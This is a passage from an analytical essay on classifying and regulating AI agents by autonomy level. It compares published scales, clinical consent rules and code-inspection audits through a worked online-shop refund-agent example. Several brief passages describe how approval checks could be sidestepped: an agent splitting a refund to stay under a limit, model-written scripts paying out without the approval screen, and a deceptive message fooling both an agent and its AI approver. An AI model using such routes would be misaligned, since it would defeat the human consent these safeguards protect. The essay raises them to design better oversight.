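The regulator's power to consider other evidence would also be useful for AI agents. A developer might advertise an agent as able to run a refund desk alone while telling the regulator that people approve its decisions. A regulator that could consider the advertisement, product demonstrations and customer reports would not have to accept the developer's claim. Proposals to certify AI agents would go further by giving someone other than the developer the final decision on the agent's level.

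Classification by design goal is harder to apply to AI agents. A carmaker designs a feature for a particular level, but the refund agent's developer may supply all four approval settings and let each shop choose. If a regulator classified the agent by its most autonomous available setting, a shop that approved each refund itself would face the same rules as one that only read the log. If the regulator considered only the setting in use, a shop could cross the boundary at any time by changing a line of configuration, and the developer might not find out. California can mostly avoid this problem because the manufacturer applies for the permit and controls the vehicles it tests.

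California's list of changes that reopen a driverless permit is a better model for agents than a single boundary. A list for the refund agent could include new permissions, higher spending limits and new kinds of customer, which can all add risk without changing the approval setting. However, each kind of work would need its own list, whereas most cars share the same basic measures of speed, place and type of road.

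Car regulators also have enforcement tools that agent regulators mostly lack. The DMV could revoke Uber's registrations and threaten Tesla's dealer licence, and anybody could see the cars in the street. A shop can run a refund agent on a rented server without registering it anywhere. Crash reporting relies on crashes having a time, a place and usually visible damage, while a mistaken refund may look the same as a correct one in the shop's accounts. Test mileage has no obvious equivalent, because 50,000 small refunds would show little about how the agent handles an organised fraud.

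Some human oversight is easier for regulators to check in software than in cars. Tesla's Level 2 declaration depended on drivers paying attention, which is difficult to verify from outside the car. An agent's orchestration code, however, can hold a payment until an employee approves it and record the time of the approval. The record can't prove that the employee read the claim, but it can show whether the code held the payment until someone approved it.

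## The scales proposed for AI agents

AI agents have no standard autonomy scale like the SAE levels, which Uber and the California DMV both used even as they disagreed over how to apply them. Researchers have proposed several scales that rank agents by different criteria: the roles that people and AI take in a task, the model's control over the program, the agent's independence from whoever directs it, or the part left to the user. A safeguard that begins at "level 4" would therefore cover different agents depending on the scale.

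### Roles that capability unlocks

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed levels for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The levels compare a system's performance with people's. An "emerging" system does as well as an unskilled person or slightly better, while "competent", "expert" and "exceptional" systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. Narrow AI performs at its level on a clearly scoped set of tasks, and AGI on a wide range.

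A second scale in the same paper ranks autonomy by how a person and an AI system share a task. Morris and colleagues pair each level with the capability that would probably make it workable:

| Level | How the person and the AI share the task | Example | Capability likely to unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1, AI as a tool | The person controls the task and automates mundane parts of it | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
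| 2, AI as a consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or emerging AGI |
| 3, AI as a collaborator | The two work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Training at chess against an AI | Expert narrow AI or competent AGI |
| 4, AI as an expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does sub-tasks | Making scientific discoveries | Expert AGI |
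| 5, AI as an agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that works alone | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

The last column lists predictions of when people could successfully adopt each way of working. Narrow systems tend to need a higher grade than general ones to reach the same autonomy level, because general systems have uneven skills and may already be expert at the task at hand.

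Products have advanced further than the table suggests. The table lists autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked", but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 agents available to the public at the end of 2025. The index included only agents that could make consequential decisions without continuous user input.

Whether any of these products belongs at level 5 depends both on how people use it and on whether it can be trusted to run unsupervised. Morris and colleagues assume that a level 5 system acts as people intend without continuous oversight, and consults them when it should. This makes level 5 an awkward trigger for safeguards. A shop that left an unreliable refund agent to run alone could argue that the safeguards didn't apply, because an agent that fails to ask for help when it should is below level 5.

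### What the model controls in the program

The scale in Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, avoids judgements of this kind by looking at the software. Its five levels depend on how much of the program's course the model determines, and the paper illustrates each with a line or two of code. At the bottom, the program simply prints the model's output. At the top, the model writes new code and the program runs it. The online shop could use a model in all five ways:

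| Level | What the model controls | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | The model summarises a complaint for an employee |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | The model sorts complaints into refunds and replacements |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | The model picks the payment tool and enters $38 |
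| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | The model looks up the order, makes the payment and writes the reply |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself | The model writes and runs a script that refunds everyone who bought a faulty kettle |

The refund agent is a multi-step agent because the model's output determines which tools run, in what order, and when the run ends. If a programmer fixed the sequence in advance and the model only filled in the amounts, the agent would drop to the tool-call level, even if employees kept approving payments as before.

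Mitchell and colleagues write that higher levels correspond to less input from the user and less code from the developers, but the two can change separately. When the shop stops approving each refund and only reads the log, the employee's input almost disappears while the developers' code stays nearly the same. If the shop instead let the model write short scripts to calculate partial refunds, the agent would reach the top level even though an employee still approved every payment.

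The paper also describes its top level inconsistently. The table of levels puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top, but the argument against building fully autonomous agents concerns systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Many coding agents run programmer-approved scripts in a sealed test environment. Such agents are fully autonomous according to the table but probably not according to the argument.

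### The driving levels, adapted

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* returns to the SAE levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. That direction usually comes from a "principal", the person or group on whose behalf the agent works, though it can also come from another AI system. They distinguish six levels:

- A.0, no autonomy: the system acts only as the principal dictates.
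- A.1, restricted: it can carry out a single automated task, and everything else happens under the principal's direct oversight.
- A.2, partial: it can carry out a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time.
- A.3, intermediate: it can perform most tasks independently but relies on the principal's input for critical decisions.
- A.4, high: it can perform all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and the principal maintains oversight outside them.
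- A.5, full: it can perform all tasks without oversight or control.

A.2 and A.4 stay close to SAE Levels 2 and 4, and the "certain circumstances" of A.4 are equivalent to an operating domain. A.3 differs more from SAE Level 3. A Level 3 car does all the driving and needs a person to take over only if it can't continue, whereas an A.3 agent needs a person for important decisions even when everything is working. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale therefore includes human approval, which J3016 doesn't cover.

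Their definitions mix ability with supervision. Each level above A.0 starts with what the system "can" or is "able" to do, and most then add what the principal does. The refund agent is technically able to send the money under all four approval settings, so its level changes with the setting only if the principal's part counts too.

Autonomy is one of four dimensions in this framework. Efficacy, an agent's power to affect its surroundings, runs from E.0 to E.5 and depends on the size of the agent's impact and the kind of environment. The environment may be simulated, physical or "mediated", meaning that the agent affects the outside world only through people. Limited impact in a physical environment scores E.3, the same as comprehensive control of a simulated one. Goal complexity runs from GC.0, for a system with no goal, to GC.5, for one that can generate its own goals without limit. Generality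 runs from G.0, for a system that can't perform a task in any domain, to G.5, for one that can do everything humans can do intellectually.

The extra dimensions distinguish systems that a safeguard based only on autonomy would treat alike. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give A.3 to both AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. AlphaGo can affect only the game it is playing, so it scores E.1 for efficacy and G.1 for generality. Claude could browse the web and operate other software, and scores E.3 and G.3. A Waymo robotaxi has higher autonomy and efficacy than Claude, at A.4 and E.4, but lower generality, at G.2.

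The dimensions aren't fully independent, however. When an employee approves each refund, the refund agent works in a mediated environment, because a person stands between its output and the money. If the employee only reads the log, the software makes the payment directly and the environment is no longer mediated. It isn't physical either, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve that category for agents that handle tangible objects. Such a payment has no obvious place among the three environments. Changing the approval setting may therefore alter the agent's efficacy as well as its autonomy.

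### The part left to the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, ranks agents by the user's role. In its research-assistant example, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

At L1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the research and asks the agent for help. The agent may suggest a search query or offer to complete a line of code, but it acts only when the user requests or approves the action. At L2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. For example, the agent might read reports while the user analyses the data. The user can change the agent's work or take it over at any point.

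At L3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which parts of the literature deserve a closer look. The user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over directly. At L4 the user is an *approver*. The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to take a consequential action, and the user can specify beforehand which actions need approval. At L5 the agent writes the whole report alone, and the user is an *observer* who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

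Feng and colleagues classified products as they stood in June 2025. They put Microsoft Copilot at L1, Gemini Deep Research at L3 and the coding agent Devin at L4. Their only examples at L5 were research systems, such as The AI Scientist.

Two of the role names are easy to confuse with those in the scale by Morris and colleagues, where "consultant" is level 2 and "collaborator" is level 3. Feng and colleagues put "collaborator" at level 2 and "consultant" at level 3 because they name the user's role instead of the AI's. A consultant waits until needed, so the AI acts more independently when the user is the consultant than when the AI is.

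It is also unclear who the user is. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request for the agent's services. In the online shop, that could be the customer, who starts every run by writing in and has the same role whatever the approval setting. The level would then never change, whether or not the employee's approval was required. For a scheme of safeguards, it makes more sense to treat the employee as the user, because the employee is the person who can stop a payment, but the definition doesn't require this.

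### Where the refund agent falls on each scale

With the employee as both user and principal, the refund agent's most natural ranks are these:

| Approval setting | Morris and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee approves each refund | 4, expert | Multi-step agent | A.3 | L4, approver |
| An employee approves a batch each night | 4, expert | Multi-step agent | A.3 | L4, approver |
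| Only refunds above $200 need approval | 4, expert | Multi-step agent | A.4 | L4, approver |
| An employee only reads the log | 5, agent | Multi-step agent | A.4 or A.5 | L5, observer |

Several of these ranks are open to argument. The strictest setting, in which an employee approves each refund, is the hardest to place on the scale of Feng and colleagues. The agent decides how to investigate a complaint and what to offer, and the employee only signs off the consequential step. That fits the role of approver, one level below the top. L1, the bottom level, also requires the user to request or approve actions, but an L1 user plans the work as well. Someone who treated the payment as the agent's only real action could still defend L1, so two careful assessors might disagree about which of these levels applies.

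On the scale of Morris and colleagues, the agent leads and the employee performs a sub-task in every setting except log-only, which reaches level 5 only if the agent can be trusted to run alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 fits the two settings in which every payment waits for a person, since a payment is a critical decision. The $200 threshold fits A.4, because the agent acts alone only in certain circumstances, in this case small refunds. The log-only setting is A.5 if "all tasks" means all of the agent's refund work and reading a log afterwards doesn't count as oversight. Otherwise it is A.4.

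On the scale of Mitchell and colleagues, the agent's level stays the same however closely the shop checks its work. The model still controls the program when it waits for an employee, because the employee can only allow or block a step that the model has chosen, and the model then chooses the next one. On a scale based on control of the program, an agent's level can change when a developer gives it new powers, but not when a shop stops checking how it uses them.

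If a law required an outside audit for any agent at level 4 or above, the choice of scale would determine when the shop needed one. On the scales of Morris and colleagues and of Feng and colleagues, it would need an audit under all four settings, including the one in which an employee approves every refund. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, it would need one only with the $200 threshold or the log. None of the scales distinguishes approving refunds individually from approving them in a nightly batch.

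Converting one scale into another is therefore risky. Staufer and colleagues required agents in their index to reach at least A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, and treated A.3 as equivalent to L2, where user and agent plan and work together. That equivalence may hold for a general-purpose assistant that shares its plans with its user. The refund agent is also at A.3 when an employee approves each payment, but the employee takes no part in planning, so L4 is a better match than L2.

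All four scales also rank one agent at a time. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) argues that debates about coding agents confuse how far a person lets one agent go with how many agents that person can coordinate, and proposes separate axes for the two. "Agency" is close to what Feng and colleagues call autonomy, and runs from suggesting actions to pursuing a goal independently. "Orchestration" runs from a single agent to a system that hands out work to many agents and involves people only when something fails. If the shop ran 40 refund agents in December with one employee approving their payments, each agent would keep its rank on the four scales, but the employee would have far less time for each refund. But Osmani also sets out a single list of six levels, the top two of which are about running many agents.

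### Does autonomy follow from capability?

The research example supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design decision. If the same model with the same tools can work at five levels, its capability can't determine the level. Feng and colleagues also object to treating autonomy as an inevitable result of more capable models, since this hides a choice that developers make. A developer may have good reasons to keep a very capable agent at a low level. For example, someone learning a language needs to practise, even if an agent could produce a perfect translation, and in high-stakes expert work a person may need to remain accountable.

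*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) also treats autonomy as a design decision, but points out that the literature has no systematic account of the techniques engineers could use to raise or lower it. A developer who wants to keep an agent at L3 therefore has no systematic guidance on how to do so.

The opposing view begins with a practical question, which is how much work someone can hand over without having to step in. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) complains that, despite conceptual frameworks such as that of Feng and colleagues, autonomy "remains vaguely defined and measured". It defines an agent's autonomy level as the most complex kind of task that the agent can reliably complete without help:

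Autonomy = max { *k* : SR(*k*) ≥ *H* }

Here *k* is the complexity of a task, SR(*k*) is the agent's success rate on tasks of that complexity, and *H* is the success rate that the user requires. Complexity is the number of distinct steps in the task. To count them, the researchers take a record of an agent's work and group low-level actions, such as mouse clicks, into steps that each serve a purpose. They don't use the time a person would need, because that also depends on the person's skill. To check the measure, they had a language model compare sampled pairs of tasks from neighbouring complexity levels, and it judged the task from the higher level to be more complex in 82.6 percent of cases.

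Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 98 percent of three-step complaints, 90 percent of six-step complaints and 70 percent of ten-step complaints, and these are the only kinds it receives. Its autonomy level is six if the shop requires 80 percent success and three if the shop requires 95 percent. The approval setting isn't part of the calculation, so the agent would have the same level whether an employee approved every payment or none.

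Users can apply this measure to decide when to divide a task into simpler parts that the agent does reliably. The measure also reflects improvements in the model, which an approval setting would not. But it covers only what an agent could do alone, not what anyone lets it do. A company whose low-scoring agent makes payments all day unsupervised would have more need of a safeguard now than a company whose very high-scoring agent has never acted without permission.

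Other authors combine the two views. Morris and colleagues write that capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but does not determine which level is used. They point out that even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, people may still want a car without automation for driving lessons, licence tests or pleasure. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect better reasoning to increase autonomy because an agent that can get past obstacles needs less guidance, but they accept that an agent's profile changes with how people deploy it. Zheng and colleagues also treat capability as only an upper limit on autonomy. In their framework, a data-repair agent at ExxonMobil ranks at the fourth level of capability but has permission to work only at the third level of autonomy.

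The word "unlock" in Morris and colleagues' account can suggest a barrier that doesn't exist. A shop can choose the log-only setting for a mediocre agent, and the payments would still go out, but with more mistakes.

The disagreement is partly about the definition of autonomy, but a bigger problem arises when the agent itself has to decide whether to involve a person. The $200 threshold avoids this problem because it is a rule in the orchestration code, which holds every larger payment however good the model is. Feng and colleagues are right that the developer's decision settles the agent's level in that case. If the shop instead tells the model to consult an employee about any refund that looks suspicious, the intended level is still L4, because the employee's role is to approve risky payments. But a model that rarely recognises fraud will rarely ask, so the shop will in effect be running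 the agent on the log-only setting without having chosen it.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty when they list how an agent can reliably determine when to seek approval as an open question for L4. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that their levels 3 to 5 may work well only if the system is good at recognising when it needs human help. Even assisted evaluation, the test that Feng and colleagues propose, would rate an agent by the least help it needs to succeed, which depends heavily on capability.

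The design view is therefore sound when ordinary code enforces the approval rule, and anyone with access to that code can see what the designers decided. When the model judges whether to ask for approval, the designers' decision shows only what they hoped would happen, so a regulator would also need to know how often the agent asks when it should.

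## Where one level ends and the next begins

A scheme of safeguards can tolerate some vagueness in its levels, but it needs at least one boundary that people can locate in practice, because the requirements change there. Four tests show whether a boundary can serve as a checkpoint:

- Two assessors with the same information, working separately, put the same agent on the same side.
- An outsider with reasonable access can observe which side the agent is on, without having to trust the developer's account of its intentions.
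- Crossing the boundary changes the likelihood or severity of harm when everything else stays the same.
- A company can't avoid the boundary by relabelling, that is, by describing the agent differently while it goes on doing the same things.

The step from SAE Level 2 to Level 3 is hard to observe because the level depends on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. Uber's dispute with California showed how much freedom this gives manufacturers to relabel their features. On the agent scales, assessors often disagree about where the boundaries fall. If an employee approves every payment, one careful assessor could rate the refund agent L1 and another could rate it L4.

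A more promising boundary is the point at which an agent acts without a person approving that particular action. When the refund agent proposes to send $38 for the cracked kettle, either an employee sees and approves that payment before it goes out, or nobody does.

### A clinical scale built on consent

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, put this point at the centre of a scale for AI systems that support clinicians' decisions. The scale appeared in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in November 2026 and has five levels:

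| Level | Name | Rough equivalent in the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The agent shows an employee the order record |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The agent recommends a refund, and the employee makes the payment |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The agent prepares the payment, and the employee releases it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The agent makes payments below $200 by itself |
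| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The agent runs the refund desk and adjusts its approach over time |

The scale assigns a level to each pair of task and action, within the workflow where people use the system. The level depends mainly on whether the system has authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises the individual case. With a $200 approval threshold, the refund agent is at A2 for a $450 refund and at A3 for a $38 one. This is more accurate than a single level for the whole agent, but it makes rules longer, because a law requiring audits would have to name the actions, such as payments at A3, instead of referring to "A3 agents".

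Liu and Liu draw two boundaries. The "action-enablement boundary", between A1 and A2, is where a system first prepares something executable, such as an order that takes effect when a clinician releases it. The clinician's authorisation must be explicit, informed and specific to the case. The "delegation boundary", between A2 and A3, is where an action can first run without anyone authorising that case at the time.

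An assessor can tell whether an agent has crossed the action-enablement boundary by checking whether the software has a payment tool and the credentials to use it. Crossing it adds some risk, because a fault in the approval code could release a payment, and clicking a button to approve a payment probably takes less thought than typing an amount. But the boundary is easy to avoid. If the agent writes out a complete payment instruction for the employee to paste into the bank's website, it has only given advice, even though the employee may pay whatever it wrote.

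Other clinical authors also treat the start of delegated execution as a major change. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places the critical transition at its Level 3, where a system moves from giving advice to carrying out delegated tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* distinguishes drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve from placing an order autonomously.

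However, authors can agree that a boundary matters without agreeing on which systems have crossed it. Liu and Liu apply their scale to documented systems and hypothetical scenarios, but leave it to independent evaluation to determine whether assessors would classify systems alike. Several raters could test this by inspecting the same orchestration code. They would probably agree fairly well in ordinary cases, since the question is whether a person approved a payment before it went out.

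Outsiders can also observe the delegation boundary reasonably well. An auditor can read the code and the approval records, and a customer can run a crude test by submitting a small complaint at three in the morning, when no staff are on duty. If the shop pays within seconds, no employee approved the payment. A delay is weaker evidence that an employee did, because the shop could have programmed it.

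The effect on risk varies more. Crossing the boundary removes a person's last chance to stop a particular payment, which matters only if that person would sometimes have stopped it. If employees rightly reject three of every hundred proposed refunds, those three will now go out, but if they approve everything unread, crossing the boundary changes almost nothing. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly argues that an agent that can generate revenue alone and one that needs a user's approval carry similar risks if a simple approval is enough.

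The action matters too. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* notes that tools at the same autonomy level can differ greatly in impact, and compares an internal administrative summary with an explanation of consent for trial participants. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (2026), also by Liu and Liu, would limit an AI system's authority over physical actions, such as repositioning a patient, according to how recoverable a failure would be. That depends on whether staff could detect the failure, interrupt it, reverse or compensate for it, and contain its consequences. The delegation boundary therefore works best as a checkpoint for a named class of actions, such as payments that the shop can't recall.

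### What counts as consent

Whether a company can avoid the boundary by relabelling depends on how a rule defines consent. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft law on clinical AI in November 2026 that contains an unusually detailed definition. As Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains, a licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes five kinds of weaker review:

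- checking only a sample of the outputs;
- checking an output once the patient already has it;
- confirming merely that the software worked or that someone filled in the paperwork;
- treating an output as approved if the clinician doesn't object;
- review by a clinician who is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge each output.

Assessors can settle most of these cases by looking at the procedure. The case of the overloaded clinician is harder, because someone has to judge how many outputs are too many.

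The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council for US states to copy, leaves companies more room to relabel their systems. It defines "supervised autonomous AI" as a system that may execute a treatment plan under a licensed provider who "retains intervening ability". A "fully autonomous" system can act without human supervision or intervention for each distinct case. A system that treats patients while a doctor watches a dashboard seems to fit both definitions, since the doctor can intervene but no case requires it. A company facing stricter rules for full autonomy would naturally call its system supervised. Under Utah's draft, watching the dashboard would not count as meaningful review.

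Utah also has a working checkpoint at the delegation boundary. Doctronic, a company, is testing an AI system there that renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can prescribe autonomously. After that, reviewers check a random sample of about 10 percent. Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a practitioner was still authorising every request in early November 2026.

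A count of 250 is easy to verify, and counting each drug class separately follows the same logic as classifying each action. But reaching that count provides limited evidence of safety. Even if the physician found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2 percent (the upper 95 percent confidence limit, roughly 3 divided by 250).

### Plans, batches, limits and silence

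Consent to a plan covers an action only if the plan fixes the details that matter, which for a refund are the payee and the amount. Suppose the refund agent proposes a plan for refunding a faulty batch of kettles, and an employee approves it. If the plan lists 212 customers with the sum each will receive, and the code blocks any payment that differs from the list, the employee has consented to every payment. If the plan is only to "refund affected customers", the employee has approved an aim, and the agent decides who gets the money.

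Plan review is one of the main differences between L3 and L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. An L3 agent revises its plan in response to the user's feedback, while an L4 agent only displays its plan. Adding plan review could therefore lower the refund agent's level without changing which payments wait for approval.

In a nightly batch, every payment waits for a person's approval. This does not cross the delegation boundary if the employee can review and remove individual entries. But reviewing 300 entries in 20 minutes leaves four seconds for each, which would probably be too little under Utah's draft. Assessors might well disagree about whether 20 seconds each is enough. A rule could avoid that dispute by capping approvals per hour. The cap would be somewhat arbitrary, but assessors could apply it consistently.

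Standing permission for refunds below a set amount is easier to classify. With a $200 threshold, the manager has consented to a class of payments, but nobody has consented to the individual $38 refund for the kettle, so every refund below the threshold is past the boundary. Utah's draft has a similar class for "directive" systems, which act under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews the action. A low limit may not keep the total small, since 500 refunds of $190 come to $95,000. An agent could also split a $570 refund into three payments of $190, so the code has to apply the limit to each customer's total.

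Some approval settings treat silence as consent after a delay, like level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's list. A refund that goes out after 12 hours without a reply is past the boundary, because nobody agreed to it. An assessor can check this quickly, since the code must specify whether an unanswered request expires or runs. The delay still gives more protection than a log, because an attentive employee can stop the refund before it goes out. A single boundary doesn't reflect that difference, so a scheme could count a veto period as one of the safeguards it requires beyond the boundary.

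The boundary between levels can be hard to see when a main agent passes parts of a job to sub-agents that have their own tools. Suppose an employee approves the main agent's request to "hand this case to payments", and a sub-agent then chooses the amount and sends the money. A review of the main agent alone would show human approval for everything it did. The assessor has to trace back from the payment to check whether a person approved it, whichever agent made the tool call.

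### When another AI gives the approval

The shop could also have a second AI system approve each refund. On Feng and colleagues' scale, one agent can be another's user, as when a chatbot passes a person's medical question to a specialist agent. A payments agent that needed another agent's approval for every action could therefore rank at L1, even if no person saw any of its payments. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* has a similar gap, since it also counts control by another AI system.

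The simplest fix would be to count only people as users. But the scale then couldn't describe an agent that took all its requests from other agents, because that agent would have no user. Feng and colleagues want to cover such arrangements because developers need to know how agents will work together. A group of only L1 agents, for instance, would wait for someone to assign tasks.

It would be better to give each agent two ranks, one relative to its immediate user and one relative to the most closely involved person who can refuse its actions. The payments agent might be L1 relative to the main agent and L5 relative to people. Developers could use the first rank when combining agents, and regulators could base safeguards on the second. The shop's customer would also no longer count as the relevant user, since a customer who requests a refund has no authority to refuse it on the shop's behalf.

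The scale would need two further changes. First, a rule would have to list the "consequential" actions for which an L4 agent seeks approval, instead of leaving the agent to recognise them. Second, the scale would have to define L5 by the absence of any required approval. At present, an L5 agent gives its user no way to be involved except an emergency off switch, so a developer could add a comment box to an agent that never needs approval and argue that it is no longer L5. With both changes, the step from L4 to L5 would match the delegation boundary for the listed actions, but the lower boundaries would still depend on judgements about who does the planning.

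An AI approver may still be useful, since it could catch a duplicate refund that a tired employee would miss. But if it uses the same model as the agent it checks, a message that deceives the agent may also deceive the approver. A scheme can require an AI approver as a safeguard without treating its approval as human consent.

### The case for abandoning levels

Some critics would give up autonomy levels altogether. In 2012 a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using them. The task force had reviewed many of the department-funded studies of autonomy levels and found them of little help in designing systems.

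The task force's main objection was that a mission consists of many functions, often running at the same time. A person may control one while a computer handles another, so a drone can be at several levels at once. The division of work also changes between take-off, flight and landing. The task force said planners had misread Sheridan's levels as a series of steps towards ever more autonomous machines, when the levels described how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment.

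The task force argued that this misreading led military programmes to concentrate on what the computer could do instead of finding the best combination of human and machine. The resulting systems handled unexpected situations badly and needed extra staff to compensate. Talk of levels also encouraged commanders' fears of uncontrolled machines, although people supervise every autonomous system to some degree. The task force wanted designers to decide explicitly who performs each function, at each rank of command and in each phase of a mission, and to examine trade-offs such as efficiency against thoroughness.

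*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, builds on the task force's findings to challenge a wider set of misconceptions about autonomy. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, also specialists in how people work with machines, wrote that the levels of automation approach "has lost its momentum and is approaching a crisis", as quoted in EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. David Kaber's article, which opens the journal issue they wrote in, notes the criticism that levels don't identify who is responsible for outcomes. This is a serious weakness for a regulator. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting a clinical robot's autonomy on four linked dimensions, so that one label can't hide differences in what the robot does, what the AI recommends, how far the workflow runs unaided and who remains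 accountable.

The main reply is that a coarse scale still helps people who don't build these systems. *Designing by Degree* presents levels as a shared language for designers, engineers, military staff and policymakers. It adapts an eight-level NASA scale by giving each level a descriptive name and stating whether a human is in the loop, on the loop or out of it. But its evaluation supports the task force's main objection. Experts considered three designs for an uncrewed naval vessel, and the one that mixed levels across the stages of a decision matched real conditions best. A U.S. Air Force report similarly keeps levels but applies them to separate functions, with control passing back and forth between people and machines.

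Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that without gradations, rules may impose identical standards on very different agents, creating either unnecessary barriers or dangerous gaps in oversight. This is a good reason to distinguish between agents, but it doesn't require a full scale of levels. A regulator may need only one boundary between actions that require an extra safeguard and actions that don't.

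The task force was advising people who design and buy military systems, and its criticism applies less to a boundary of this kind. Classifying each action separately allows a system to be at several levels at once, and checking consent at the moment of action accounts for control that shifts during a task. The complaint about neglecting the human side still applies, because consent offers little protection if the employee lacks the time or information to refuse.

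### Which boundaries survive

The candidates compare as follows:

| Boundary | Would assessors agree? | Can an outsider observe it? | Does crossing it change the risk? | Does it resist relabelling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent first prepares an executable action | Probably | Yes, from its tools and credentials | Slightly | No, a person can paste in the agent's instructions |
| The user no longer reviews the plan | Often not, because plans vary in detail | Partly | Only if the plan fixes the important details | No, a vague plan can still count as reviewed |
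| An action runs without a person's consent to it | Probably, if the rule defines consent | Yes, from code and approval records | Yes, if reviewers would have refused some actions | Yes, if silence, sampling and AI approval don't count |
| The program runs code that the model wrote | Probably | Yes, from the code | Yes, if that code can affect anything important | Mostly, though a very general tool can serve the same purpose |

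The delegation boundary comes closest to passing all four tests, provided the rule names the actions and defines consent about as precisely as Utah's draft does. It is weakest on agreement between assessors, which is reasonable to expect but has not yet been measured.

The boundary at which a program starts running code written by the model is also worth keeping, because crossing it can undermine human consent. If the refund agent can write a script that runs with the shop's bank credentials, the script can send money without calling the payment tool, so the approval screen never appears. An employee who approves the script may not be able to tell which payments it will make. To rely on consent, an assessor has to find out which code can use the credentials and confirm that every way of making a payment requires a person's approval.

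## Testing and certifying a level before deployment

Before the refund agent goes live, an outsider can check which of its actions wait for a person, either by reading its orchestration code or by running it on test complaints. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried code inspection on real applications. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes both a way to test a running agent and a certificate stating the highest level at which it may operate.

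### Reading the code

Cihon and colleagues rated ten applications by inspection, without running them. All ten used AutoGen, an open-source framework with ready-made orchestration code, so the raters could look for the same settings in each. Inspection costs less than running an agent on realistic tasks and avoids the risk that the agent will do damage during the assessment.

The raters scored five attributes. Actions and environment describe an agent's impact, while the other three describe oversight:

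| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host computer | Access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on the number of exchanges | Flexible, with no limit |
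| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Each rating depended mainly on a setting that the raters could search for. For example, AutoGen has a setting called "human_input_mode", which takes the values "always", "terminate" and "never". Another setting limits how many replies an agent may give before it stops, and a third controls whether code runs inside a container.

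Cihon and colleagues define autonomy as the ability to implement decisions without human oversight, but their ratings also depend on what the agent can affect. Giving the refund agent a tool for running code would therefore raise its rating for actions, whatever its approval setting. The method also produces five ratings instead of one level, so a law that required an audit at "level 4" couldn't use them directly. It could, however, refer to the rating for human involvement alone.

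Three researchers scored the ten applications and then agreed on final ratings. Eight applications received the highest rating for actions, and seven received the highest rating for human involvement, which is given to agents that never have to consult anyone. Developers had mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, although Composio consistently ran code outside the protective container. If developers usually accept the defaults, the people who write a framework decide how much oversight many agents get, and a regulator might achieve more by influencing those people than by inspecting each application.

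### How far the raters agreed

Cihon and colleagues measured the raters' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares it with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

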